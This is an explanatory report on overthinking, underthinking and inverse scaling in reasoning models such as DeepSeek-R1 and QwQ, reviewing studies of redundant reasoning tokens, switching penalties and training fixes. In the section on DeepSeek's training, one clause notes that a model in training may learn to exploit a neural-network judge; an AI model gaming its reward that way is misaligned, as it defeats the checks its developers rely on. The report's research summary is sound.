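# Overthinking, underthinking and inverse scaling in reasoning models

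## What do overthinking, underthinking and inverse scaling mean?

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An ordinary chat model starts its reply at once, and on a mathematics problem it usually writes out one solution and stops. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers, in which it works through the problem, checks its work and makes fresh attempts. OpenAI introduced o1, the model that made reasoning models widely known, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Anyone can read R1's chains of thought, whereas OpenAI hides o1's, so much of the research on how these models reason uses R1 and smaller models trained on its output.

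Longer chains of thought came with large gains on hard problems. But from the end of 2024, researchers also reported that a model may keep reasoning after it has the answer (overthinking), drop a good idea too soon (underthinking), or do worse on some tasks the longer it reasons (inverse scaling in test-time compute).

### Reasoning tokens, reasoning effort and outcome reward

Reasoning tokens are the tokens that make up a model's chain of thought. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a developer guide from the time of GPT-5.5, gives an example in which the model produced 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning tokens and the other 162 were visible to the reader. OpenAI does not show developers the reasoning tokens, but it bills them as output, and they take up room in the context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. A model may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands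 of them on one prompt. If a developer sets the output cap too low, the model can reach it while still reasoning and return nothing, and the developer still pays.

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer, as opposed to the computation used to train it. For reasoning models, it depends mostly on the number of reasoning tokens. Many of these models have a reasoning effort setting to adjust it. OpenAI's settings run from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "xhigh", while other developers let users set a token budget. OpenAI says its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks at every setting, and it recommends that developers choose "xhigh" only where their own tests show a clear benefit.

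The habit of writing long chains comes from training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on the model of the same name, describes a training loop. The training program takes a question, samples a group of outputs from the current model, gives each output a reward, and adjusts the model so that outputs with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely. DeepSeek used fixed rules to set the rewards. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, it matched the answer against the known one or ran the model's code, and it also checked the format. It avoided using a second neural network as judge, because a model in training may learn to exploit such a judge. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* summarizes the scheme for mathematics and code as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A reward that depends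 only on whether the final answer is correct is called an outcome reward.

For example, suppose the program samples eight chains for one question, and two reach the right answer. Each correct chain gets a reward of 1 and each wrong chain gets 0, so the average is 0.25. Each correct chain is then 0.75 above the average and each wrong chain 0.25 below it. The program divides these differences by the spread of the group's rewards and uses the result to decide how much more or less likely to make each chain. If all eight chains are right, or all eight wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The calculation doesn't include length, so a correct chain of 300 tokens earns the same reward as a correct chain of 9,000.

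It was reasonable to expect longer chains to help, because a model produces each token from all the text before it, including its own chain. It can therefore use an intermediate result it has written down at every later step, and it can return to a step that went wrong. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the gains of reasoning models come from longer text and owe little to deeper computation on each token.

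The best-known early result is in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) papers, a contest for strong high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each. GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, solved 12% (a table in the appendix gives 9.3% for single attempts). The two models were trained differently, so this gap does not isolate the effect of reasoning length. A plot of o1's accuracy on the exam gave more direct evidence, with accuracy climbing steadily as test-time compute increased. The compute axis was logarithmic, so each equal step along it multiplied the amount of computation.

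### Overthinking: waste and harm

Overthinking means continuing to reason after the answer is available. Suppose a customer pays for a seven-euro book with a ten-euro note. The cashier sees that the change is three euros, but she counts it out on her fingers, adds three back to seven and asks a colleague before handing it over. The extra checks delay the queue without changing the answer.

*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) popularized the term "overthinking" with the example of a model that solved the sum in the title thirteen times. The paper applied the term to simple questions, on which models use a lot of computation for minimal benefit. This report uses it slightly more broadly, to include cases where a model keeps reasoning after reaching the answer to a hard question.

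If the fourth check had confused the cashier and she had handed over four euros, that would have been harmful overthinking, which means reaching a correct answer and then losing it by reasoning further. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) use a test to distinguish harmful overthinking from mere waste. They cut a chain after every step, make the model answer from what it has written so far, and note the first step at which this forced answer is correct. If the full chain also ends in a correct answer, everything after that step was wasted, which they call "verbose" overthinking. If it ends in a wrong answer, the overthinking was harmful.

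Finding the first correct step requires the answer key, so researchers can use the ideal stopping point to evaluate a model, but a model in use could not apply it. The method also counts a lucky guess as having reached the answer. Caldarella and colleagues reply that they found more harmful overthinking on free-answer questions than on multiple-choice questions, where guesses are more likely to be right. This makes luck an unlikely explanation for the whole effect, though it does not show that the model had actually solved the problem when it first gave the right answer.

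*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) also reports that a larger surplus of reasoning tokens did not imply a larger loss of accuracy. It compares six models on four groups of benchmarks (standard test sets), with sixteen chains for every question and repeated forced answers along each chain. The models averaged 8,281 reasoning tokens per answer, many of them generated after accuracy had peaked. In the experiments of Caldarella and colleagues, common early-stopping methods removed up to half of the verbose overthinking but did not reduce the harmful kind.

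### Underthinking

Underthinking means dropping a promising line of reasoning before following it through, even if the reasoning as a whole is long. For example, a man who has lost his key remembers wearing his blue coat and checks one of its pockets, then moves on to the kitchen drawer, the car and the garden. He gives up after an hour without checking the coat's other pocket, where the key was.

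*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as underthinking only if at least one of the ideas it abandoned could have led to the correct answer. A model that jumps from one bad idea to another does not count, because it may simply not understand the problem. An underthinking chain can therefore be very long, and detecting one requires judging the quality of the abandoned ideas.

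*Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025) uses "underthinking" differently, to mean writing fewer tokens than a hard question needs. The two kinds of underthinking need different fixes, because a larger token budget might help a model that stops too early but would do little for one that keeps changing its approach.

### Inverse scaling in test-time compute

Overthinking and underthinking describe single chains of reasoning, while inverse scaling in test-time compute means that accuracy on a whole task falls as reasoning gets longer. Suppose a hundred people must each say which of two parcels is heavier. Given five seconds, they lift both, and nearly all of them choose correctly. Given ten minutes, they begin to consider the size of the boxes, the stamps and the sender's address, and a fifth of them choose the wrong parcel.

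Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which reasoning models become less accurate as they reason longer. They call a trend inverse only if accuracy falls by more than two percentage points and the confidence intervals (margins of statistical error) do not overlap. If the intervals overlap, they count a fall of that size as noise.

Harmful overthinking can occur without inverse scaling. For example, 60 of 100 chains might give the right answer if the model stopped at 2,000 tokens. If continuing makes 3 of those answers wrong and corrects 10 of the other 40, accuracy rises to 67%, even though overthinking harmed three chains. Inverse scaling appears only when the losses outnumber the corrections across the whole task.

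Two debates with similar names or subjects are separate from the question of what happens when the same model reasons for longer on the same question. The first is about inverse scaling with model size, where accuracy falls as developers make a model larger. The best-known tasks that show this come from the Inverse Scaling Prize, and Gema and colleagues found little inverse scaling on them when they lengthened the reasoning instead. The second is about reasoning models that fail as puzzles get harder. Shojaee and colleagues found in 2025, according to a summary by Hu and colleagues, that reasoning effort first grows with a puzzle's complexity and then declines, even when the model has tokens left.

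### Three ways to compare length with accuracy

The easiest comparison is between answers to different questions. A researcher gives a model a whole benchmark and checks whether its long answers are wrong more often than its short ones, which they usually are. Su and colleagues found that a small model trained on R1's output averaged 2,907 tokens in its correct answers to the MATH benchmark of competition problems, and 6,521 in its incorrect ones. This comparison is misleading because hard questions lead to both longer reasoning and more wrong answers, so longer answers would be wrong more often even if length did no harm.

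A researcher can remove that problem by drawing several samples of the same question. Sampling involves chance, so the length of a model's chain varies between attempts. Su and colleagues ranked ten samples per question by length, and Gema and colleagues did the same with five. The kind of question still affects the result. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), length made a difference mainly on questions that the model solves on some attempts and fails on others. Accuracy on those questions was highest for chains of about the average length of the correct ones, or slightly shorter.

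The weakness of this design is that the model still sets the length. A chain may run long because the model made an early mistake, in which case the error caused the length. Token caps can also distort the results. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, capped chains at 4,096 tokens and found that the cap had cut off 41% of all chains from the smaller of their two main models. Those chains filled the longest group and lowered its accuracy.

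The remaining design forces the model to stop or to continue, so that the researcher controls the length. This can take several forms:

- Zhou and colleagues make a copy of the chain every 512 tokens, close the reasoning in the copy and demand an answer, while the original runs on undisturbed.
- *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) goes the other way and prompts the model to "Wait" and think again, which raised accuracy at first and lowered it later. The paper attributes much of the early gain to answers that varied more, with no real improvement in the reasoning.
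- Gema and colleagues state a token budget in the prompt or use the model's effort setting.

Any of these interventions may itself change the answer. Adding "Wait" hints to the model that it made a mistake, and a model forced to answer in mid-chain may give an answer it would not have given unprompted. Zhou and colleagues checked the second problem in cases where a truncated chain also gave an answer without forcing, and the forced and unforced answers were both right or both wrong in 85.7% of them. Stated budgets control length only loosely, and Gema and colleagues found a modest correlation between the tokens they asked for and the tokens they got. Averages of forced answers can also mislead if they include only the chains still running at each length, because as length grows, a larger share of those chains are on hard questions (the selection effect).

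Whether longer reasoning appears to hurt accuracy can depend on how an experiment varies its length. Gema and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 a trivial counting question surrounded by irrelevant numbers. Accuracy fell steeply from the shortest to the longest responses when they ranked the model's own samples by length, but stayed flat when they set the reasoning budget themselves.

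## How much reasoning do models waste on easy questions?

In December 2024, Chen and colleagues, most of them at Tencent, asked several models "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?" On average, the reasoning models used 1,953% more tokens than ordinary chat models, or about twenty times as many, to reach the same answer. Because one question is weak evidence, the team then tested reasoning models on thousands of mathematics problems.

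### Counting repeated solutions

The study tested two reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. The problems came from three test sets of increasing difficulty: ASDIV (2,305 elementary-school word problems), GSM8K (1,319 problems that a middle-school student should be able to solve) and MATH500 (500 high-school competition problems). Another language model then split each response into "solutions", each a stretch of text that states an answer. Most responses contained two to four solutions.

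In more than 92% of the responses that reached a correct answer at any point, the first solution was already correct, and it generally took up less than 60% of the tokens. On ASDIV, QwQ's first solution averaged 287 tokens, or 38.7% of the response. The later solutions added few new ideas. The second usually checked the first by the same method, the third was more likely to try a different one, and after that the share of new methods declined.

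Chen and colleagues turned this into a measure called outcome efficiency. For each question, let T be the number of tokens in the response and U the number up to the first correct answer. Let c be 1 if the response contains at least one correct solution and 0 if it does not. For N questions:

outcome efficiency = (1/N) × Σ (c × U / T)

In the "2 plus 3" example, QwQ wrote 901 tokens and had stated the right answer after 39 of them, so its efficiency was 39/901, or 4.3%. A second measure also counts tokens spent on a new method as useful, even if the answer is already known. QwQ solved the sum thirteen times using seven methods, including counting objects and converting the numbers to binary or Roman numerals, so it scores 35.8% on this measure.

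Both models had an outcome efficiency between 42% and 52% on the three test sets, so roughly half of their tokens came after the first correct answer. The table compares R1 with Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary chat model from Meta that wrote one solution per question.

| Test set | Llama tokens | Llama accuracy | R1 tokens | R1 accuracy | R1 solutions per response | R1 outcome efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
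| ASDIV | 166 | 95.6% | 845 | 97.1% | 4.5 | 45.9% |
| GSM8K | 220 | 92.6% | 1,056 | 96.4% | 4.3 | 48.9% |
| MATH500 | 553 | 75.4% | 2,704 | 96.4% | 4.3 | 51.0% |

R1 used about five times as many tokens as Llama on every test set. It was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than Llama on ASDIV and 21 points more accurate on MATH500. The two models differ in more than their reasoning, so the chain of thought may not account for the whole gain. Outcome efficiency is a poor way to compare them, because a model that writes only one solution gets a score equal to its accuracy. Llama therefore scores 75.4% on MATH500, well above R1, although R1 solved far more problems.

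On MATH500, R1 and QwQ wrote more solutions to each easy problem than to each hard one. R1 averaged 4.6 solutions per problem at the two easiest levels and 3.9 at the two hardest, while QwQ averaged 3.7 and 3.0. Total tokens still rose with difficulty because each solution to a hard problem was longer.

### Cutting the chain short

Chen and colleagues could count tokens as surplus only after the model had written down an answer, but a model may be able to answer earlier. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, looked for that earlier point by forcing models to answer early.

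They first split each chain into steps, at paragraph breaks and before words such as "Wait" or "So". They then forced an answer after the first step, after the second, and so on, and allowed at most 64 tokens for it, which left the model little room to go on working. (For chains of more than 30 steps, they tried about 30 evenly spaced cuts.) If the first correct forced answer comes after step k of a chain with N steps:

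redundancy = 1 − k/N

A chain of 20 steps that gives the right answer after the first step is thus 95% redundant.

The experiment covered R1, QwQ-32B, Qwen3-30B-Thinking and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output. Each model wrote three chains for each of 60 GSM8K problems and 150 MATH500 problems. Zhai and colleagues measured redundancy only in the 1,880 of 2,520 chains that ended in a correct answer. Average redundancy ranged from 61% for the small model on MATH500 to 93% for QwQ on GSM8K. In six of the eight combinations of model and test set, the median chain needed only its first step. Redundancy fell as problems got harder, but was still 46% to 85% at the hardest level of MATH500.

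The share of necessary steps varied widely between chains. On a question about the domain of log x², R1 wrote 86 steps, and the first was enough. The others rederived the result in different ways and considered whether "log" meant the natural logarithm. On a problem about converting between number bases, R1 wrote 45 steps, and all of them were necessary.

Zhai and colleagues then repeated the measurement by giving the shortened chains to GPT-4o-mini, a small non-reasoning model from OpenAI, and asking it for the answer. By this measure, redundancy ranged from 31% to 60%. On MATH500, it fell from 69% to 58% for R1 and from 91% to 31% for Qwen3. Zhai and colleagues attribute Qwen3's large drop to its familiarity with its own writing style, which would let it extract an answer from text that another model cannot use.

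Qwen3 may also have been able to answer many of the questions without any chain. The first step of a chain often does little more than restate the problem, and a model that can already solve the problem will give the answer after any step. The experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations, because the shortest chain it tested had one step. The figures from the outside judge have a similar weakness. GPT-4o-mini can solve some of the problems by itself, which raises the measured redundancy, and it may fail to finish a calculation that Qwen3 would have finished, which lowers it.

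Caldarella and colleagues did include the empty chain in their test of reasoning models that work with images. The models often gave their first correct forced answer at zero steps. On AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, the model VL-Rethinker scored 82.4% with no reasoning and 83.6% with its full chain. The chain mattered much more on MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with figures, where the model R1-VL scored 26.2% without it and 52.8% with it. A high redundancy figure may therefore mean that a test set contains many questions the model can answer without reasoning. The chain still wastes tokens on those questions, but the figure is little evidence of how useful the steps are on questions where the model needs them.

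Zhai and colleagues' method has other features that affect the result:

- The 640 chains that ended in a wrong answer are missing. Wrong answers are more common on hard problems, where redundancy is lower, so leaving them out probably raises the average.
- As in other tests based on forced answers, a lucky guess counts, which makes a chain look more redundant.
- The figure for R1 on MATH500 is uncertain. The main results put it at 69%, but a check on the rule for splitting chains into steps gives about 76% and describes this as a match.

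They also deleted single steps from the middle of chains, and fewer than 9% of the deletions changed the forced answer. This is weaker evidence of waste than it seems, because a chain may work out a number in one step and repeat it in the next. Deleting either step alone then changes nothing, but deleting both might.

Another way to measure waste is to count how much of the chain comes after the model has settled on its final answer, whether or not that answer is right. *APR* (2026) took this approach with a small model trained on R1's output and found redundancy of nearly 45%. Chains that ended in a wrong answer also continued after the answer had stopped changing, so counting only correct chains misses part of the waste. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) ran a similar analysis on five models and five benchmarks and found that 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens came after the model had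 reached its final answer.

These results are close to what Chen and colleagues found. About half of the tokens come after the model has written down its answer. Forcing the model to answer gives a higher estimate of waste, because the model can often answer before it has written anything down.

### Reasoning switched on and off

The most direct way to test whether a question needs reasoning is to give it to the same model with and without reasoning. This is possible with the Qwen3 models because users can switch off their thinking mode. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues, 2025) tested fourteen models, some of them Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters and the rest trained on R1's output. The six datasets contained simple reasoning problems, such as school arithmetic and dates, and questions that mostly test recall of facts.

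Zhang and colleagues conclude that thinking takes five to twenty times longer on simple questions, with little or no improvement. On the recall questions, thinking made a negligible difference at every model size. It also helped little on the easiest arithmetic. On first-grade ASDIV problems, the largest Qwen3 model scored 97.4% without thinking, using 47 words per answer, and 100% with thinking, using 320.

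The conclusion is too strong for the harder school problems. Thinking raised the same model's accuracy from 76.0% to 90.4% on fifth-grade ASDIV problems and from 74.8% to 91.5% on GSM8K, while its answers grew from 118 words to 1,022. Part of this gain may come from the model's low accuracy without thinking, because Llama-3.3-70B, a smaller model that does no separate reasoning, scored 92.6% on GSM8K in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

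Zhang and colleagues classify 80% of the extra computation on GSM8K as waste. They define overthinking as the additional length on questions that the model already gets right without thinking, which make up about three-quarters of GSM8K. To avoid this waste, a system would have to know in advance which questions the model would get wrong without thinking.

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on simple questions from 72 domains. Reasoning models often spent hundreds of extra tokens on the simplest questions without doing any better. On the benchmark's hard tasks, however, large models without reasoning often did worse than much smaller models with it. Switching reasoning off for every question would therefore save tokens but lead to many wrong answers.

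### Basic arithmetic

*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that training a model to reason at length can make it worse at basic arithmetic. The paper tests 53 models on fourteen tasks, such as sorting, adding, dividing and finding the average. Many of the tasks involve lists of up to 64 numbers between −1,000 and 1,000. A program generated new problems for the tests, so the models could not have seen them in training.

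Microsoft's Phi-4 answered 78.9% of the problems correctly with an average of 379 tokens, while its reasoning version, Phi-4-reasoning, answered 72.2% correctly with an average of 6,066. Both models got one division problem right, but Phi-4 used 47 tokens and Phi-4-reasoning used 1,456 because it checked the result three times.

The other pairs of models in the same results show the opposite. The smaller Phi-4-mini scored 54.6%, and its reasoning version scored 70.2%. Qwen2.5-14B scored 63.7% with 260 tokens per answer, while Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model of the same size from the next generation, scored 86.5% with 3,608. The two Qwen models differ in more than their reasoning, so that comparison is loose. But in both pairs the longer answers came with a gain of at least 15 points, so Phi-4 looks like an exception. Some of the "basic" tasks also aren't very basic. Adding 64 numbers without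 a calculator takes many steps, so it makes sense for a model to write down the running total.

Srivastava and colleagues also limited answers to 1,024 tokens, and the accuracy of Phi-4-reasoning fell to 53.5%. They interpret this to mean that the model relies on long exploration and cannot adapt to having fewer tokens. With this limit, its answers averaged 1,014 tokens, so nearly all of them must have reached it, and some accuracy was lost because the model was cut off before it had stated an answer. More than half of the answers still counted as correct, which suggests that on many problems the model had written the right number within the first 1,024 tokens and would have gone on for thousands more.

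Some of the strongest models in the study gained nothing from more reasoning. OpenAI's o3 scored 97% at low, medium and high effort, using about 8% more tokens at the higher settings, and GPT-5 scored 97% at both medium and high. Accuracy had little room to improve, so the extra tokens were mostly wasted, but they did no measurable harm.

To see how the models used the tokens, Srivastava and colleagues read and labelled about 5,000 responses. In about 11%, the extra text broke the problem into steps that a reader could verify. Most of the other long responses repeated checks that had already succeeded, contradicted themselves or explored irrelevant possibilities. Fewer than 2% failed to stop.

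### What checking is worth

All of these measures count a check as waste if the answer was already right, but that information isn't available when the model decides whether to check. Suppose a model gets 92 out of 100 questions right at the first attempt, and a second look corrects the other eight. These measures would count 92 checks as waste, although without checking the model would get eight more questions wrong.

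Even though the first solution is usually correct, stopping there could lower accuracy. R1 scored 96.4% on MATH500. If as many as 8% of its successes depended on a later solution, stopping after the first would reduce its score to about 89% and triple its errors. The loss was smaller when Chen and colleagues retrained QwQ on responses that ended at the first correct solution. Its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 93.0% to 91.0%, or to 92.8% when the training responses kept one more solution. The two-point drop amounts to ten problems and could be due to chance.

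Zhang and colleagues obtained a larger effect by stopping models while they were reasoning. On difficult date calculations, they stopped a model once it had confirmed its latest answer twice in a row. With this rule, Qwen3-32B wrote about half as much, but its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 68.9%. Waiting for a third confirmation raised accuracy to 80.2%, and the answers were still about 40% shorter than without the rule.

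For the largest Qwen3 model, the two-confirmation rule halved the length and raised accuracy from 52.9% to 62.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference from Qwen3-32B to how the two models reason. Qwen3-32B tends to approach the right answer in stages and reach it late, so stopping early often leaves it with a wrong answer. The largest model moves between several candidate answers, and it may find the right one early and then abandon it.

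Zhai and colleagues tried a cruder rule on R1 that stopped the chain when the last number mentioned was the same in two consecutive steps. The rule removed 68% of the words, close to the 69% redundancy they had measured, but accuracy on MATH500 fell from 72.5% to 32.5%. R1 often repeats an intermediate result before it carries out the final calculation, so the rule stopped some chains before they reached the answer. A redundancy of 69% therefore does not mean that a user could cut 69% of the tokens without losing accuracy.

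### Newer models

Several of these papers appeared in 2026, but the models in them are mostly older. Zhai and colleagues used models from 2025, as did *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (October 2026), which found that 64.3% of reasoning tokens came after accuracy peaked. One reason for using older models is that researchers force an answer by cutting the reasoning chain short, which they can't do if the chain is hidden. With hidden chains, they can tell from the bill how long the model reasoned, but not when it reached its answer.

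*Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, a 2025 comparison by the AI company Nous Research, used billed tokens to measure how much models reason. Five of its questions had one-word answers, such as the capital of Australia. All the models answered these correctly, but they used hundreds of reasoning tokens on average. Most models with openly available weights used about four times as many tokens as the closed models that used the fewest, and the worst used up to ten times as many. At July 2025 prices, this often cancelled out the open models' lower price per token. Newer versions of the closed models used fewer tokens than earlier ones, which Nous Research attributes to efforts to reduce costs, while newer versions of DeepSeek's and Qwen's models used more.

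OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open model from August 2025 whose chains of thought are visible, shows how far a developer can reduce unnecessary reasoning. When Nous Research asked which continent Brazil is on, the model's chain of thought consisted of the question and the answer. A version of R1 from May 2025 wrote a paragraph that double-checked that Brazil is in South America and raised the possibility that the question came from a school assignment. On a contest problem about apple trees, gpt-oss-120b averaged 268 reasoning tokens and R1 averaged 3,104.

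Shorter chains can still contain a large share of surplus tokens. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* tested six models, including the smaller gpt-oss-20b, and found that in all six at least 41% of the reasoning came after accuracy had peaked. The number of wasted tokens depends on the length of the chain as well as on that share. If half of each chain on the apple-tree problem were surplus, gpt-oss-120b would waste 134 tokens and R1 would waste 1,552.

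## Do models abandon good approaches too early?

On easy questions, most of the extra tokens in a long chain come after the model has reached a correct answer. On hard questions, a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens and still get the answer wrong. In January 2025, Wang and colleagues, a Tencent team that shared several members with Chen's, proposed that many of these failures happen because the model finds a workable approach early, drops it, and spends the rest of the chain on other approaches.

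### Counting switches

Wang and colleagues define a "thought" as a stretch of a chain that follows one approach. To find where thoughts begin and end, they read answers by QwQ-32B-Preview and collected phrases that signal a change of approach, such as "alternatively". Llama-3.3-70B then searched every response for these phrases and classified each occurrence as a real change or a habit of style. The researchers divided the chain only at the real changes.

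They tested QwQ and R1 on the hardest level of MATH500, on 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, and on AIME problems, including the 30 from 2024. The number of thoughts rose with difficulty across the levels of MATH500. Chen and colleagues had found that the number of solutions fell with difficulty, but both results can hold because a thought doesn't have to end in an answer. On hard problems, the models try more approaches and state an answer less often.

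On average, wrong answers contained 225% more tokens and 418% more switches than right ones, so the models wrote over a third fewer tokens per switch when they were wrong. Two ordinary chat models showed no significant difference in length between wrong and right answers.

Hard problems could cause both the switching and the errors, because someone who has no idea how to solve a problem will also try one approach after another. Wang and colleagues therefore needed evidence that the abandoned approaches were good ones.

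### Judging the abandoned approaches

Two models trained on R1's output, with 70 billion and 32 billion parameters, judged each thought. Each judge received the problem, the thought and the correct answer, with instructions to check the thought, continue the reasoning if it could lead to the correct answer, and give a confidence score out of 2. A thought counted as correct if at least one judge gave it a 2.

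By this test, over 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one correct thought. Wang and colleagues then defined an underthinking score, which measures how much of each wrong answer came after the first correct thought. For each wrong answer, let T be its total number of tokens and F the number up to the end of the first correct thought. If the answer contains no correct thought, F equals T and the answer adds nothing to the score. For N wrong answers:

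underthinking score = (1/N) × Σ (1 − F / T)

In one example, QwQ was given a problem with two equations. In its first thought, it identified them as ellipses centred at (0, 0) and (20, 11), and the judges decided that this approach could lead to the answer. That thought ended at token 411. QwQ had 24 more thoughts and ended with a guess at token 7,681. The score for this answer is 1 − 411/7,681, or 0.946.

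Average scores ranged from 37.0% for R1 to 75.7% for DeepSeek-R1-Preview, an earlier version of the same model, both on AIME 2024. These two figures come from very little data, since R1 got only eight of the 30 problems wrong and the earlier version sixteen.

These numbers depend on how accurate the judges are. Wang and colleagues tested the judges on the last thought of each of 90 AIME answers by QwQ, counting the thought as correct if the answer was. The judges accepted 82.9% of the 35 correct thoughts, but also 18.2% of the 55 incorrect ones. One accepted thought is enough to put a wrong answer among the 70%, so the chance of a mistake grows with the number of thoughts. If the judges' errors were independent, they would accept at least one thought in 70% of wrong answers made up of six incorrect thoughts (1 − 0.818⁶). Errors on the same problem are probably related, which would lower that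 chance, but many wrong answers contain more than six thoughts, which would raise it.

The judges were also better at mathematics than one of the models they were judging. The smaller judge solved 61.4% of the AIME 2024 problems by itself, compared with 38.3% for QwQ. It may have solved some problems from a vague opening that QwQ could not have developed, especially with the correct answer in front of it. An accepted thought shows that a stronger model could finish from that point, but not that QwQ would have succeeded by persisting. The check on 90 last thoughts is weak evidence on this point, since last thoughts are usually much closer to an answer than first ones.

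### Penalizing the switch

A more direct test is to make the model switch less and see whether it gets more answers right. Wang and colleagues did this without any retraining. Before a model writes each token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher score makes a token more likely. Their thought-switching penalty changes some of these scores:

1. It starts from a list of tokens that introduce a new approach, such as "alternatively".
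2. For the first 600 tokens of each thought, it subtracts 3 from the score of every token on the list.
3. After 600 tokens, it restores the normal scores until the next thought begins.

Subtracting 3 divides a token's odds by about 20, so a token with a 50% chance of coming next drops to about 5%. The model can still switch early, but only if switching is much more likely than any way of continuing. Wang and colleagues chose the values 3 and 600 on 60 AIME problems from 2022 and 2023, then applied them unchanged to the test sets, with 32 attempts per problem.

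| Model | Test set | Accuracy | Accuracy with penalty | Switching words per answer | Switching words with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | MATH500, hardest level | 83.1% | 83.7% | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | GPQA Diamond | 57.6% | 59.1% | 21.1 | 7.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | AIME 2024 | 38.3% | 44.1% | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| 32B model trained on R1's output | AIME 2024 | 61.4% | 64.1% | 8.2 | 4.5 |
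| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2024 | 73.8% | 74.8% | 13.8 | 5.7 |

Accuracy rose in all five cases, which is some evidence that models lose correct answers by switching too early. But the gains were mostly small, and they weren't proportional to the reduction in switching. On AIME 2024, the penalty removed 14% of QwQ's switching words and accuracy rose by 5.8 points, while it removed 59% of R1's and accuracy rose by 1 point. R1 had less room to improve, but if premature switching caused most of its errors, removing more than half of the switches should have corrected more than a few of them.

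The underthinking score also fell with the penalty, from 40.6 to 35.8 for QwQ on AIME 2024. This version of the score counts every correct answer as zero, so it falls whenever accuracy rises. Dividing it by the share of wrong answers gives about 66% without the penalty and 64% with it, so the answers that were still wrong showed almost as much underthinking as before.

Asking the model to persist did not work as well as the penalty. When a prompt told R1 to complete every idea and not give up halfway, its accuracy on AIME 2024 was 72.4%, compared with 73.8% without the prompt, and it switched approaches after fewer tokens.

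Later tests by other groups found similar or smaller gains from the penalty. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SteadyThought*, applied it to four models on two mathematics sets, AIME 2024 and a set of programming problems. Average accuracy rose by 0.05 to 1.75 points, depending on the model, and answers stayed about the same length. But Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 62.1% to 58.3%.

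### SmartSwitch: intervening only on promising ideas

The penalty discourages every early switch, including those that leave a bad idea. In *SmartSwitch*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to block only the harmful switches. When a phrase such as "alternatively" appears while the model is writing, a process reward model, which is a second model trained to rate the individual steps of a solution, scores the thought that has just ended.

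If the score is above 0.7, the program deletes the start of the new thought, returns to the end of the old one and inserts a prompt that begins "Wait, this seems like a promising idea". The model continues from there. If the score is lower, the program allows the switch. The program intervenes at most three times per problem.

The team tested four models of 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters trained on R1's output, along with QwQ-32B, the successor to the preview version that Wang and colleagues used. Reported accuracy rose by 4.1 to 11.2 points on AIME 2024, by 10 to 23.3 points on AIME 2025, and by 0.6 to 2 points on MATH500, where the models already did well. Answers on AIME 2024 ranged from 14% shorter to 2% longer.

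These gains are much larger than those from the penalty, but they depend heavily on the exact threshold. With a threshold of 0.70, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 66.7% of the AIME 2024 problems. At both 0.69 and 0.71 it solved 43.3%, below the 55.5% it solved without intervention. QwQ-32B and the 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output also scored below their baselines at both of these thresholds. A small change in the threshold should affect only the few thoughts that score close to it, so a real effect would be unlikely to appear at 0.70 but not at 0.69 or 0.71.

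The reported scores may also come from single runs, although Zhang, Wu and colleagues describe them as averages over 32 responses per problem. All ten of their AIME scores with SmartSwitch equal a whole number of problems out of 30, which would be very unlikely for such averages. If they are single runs, each problem is worth 3.3 points and chance could explain part of the gain.

In one control experiment, the program intervened at every switch, up to the same limit of three, and the smallest model's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 20.0% to 18.9%. Telling a model to persist helps little unless something identifies the ideas worth pursuing. The other three process reward models the team tried raised the same score only to between 21.1% and 24.8%.

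### SteadyThought: training models to persist

Peng and colleagues changed the model itself, using a training method from October 2026. The method first divides a reasoning chain into thoughts. It finds the boundaries by looking for phrases such as "another approach" and, because some changes of approach come without such a phrase, for places where the model's prediction of the next token is unusually uncertain.

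The method then tests each thought by giving the model only the question and that thought, blocking words such as "wait" and "but", and letting the model continue to an answer. If the answer is correct, the thought counts as promising, and the continuation becomes the preferred example in a training pair. The rejected example is whatever the model originally wrote after the thought. Training on many such pairs makes the model more likely to keep pursuing a promising thought.

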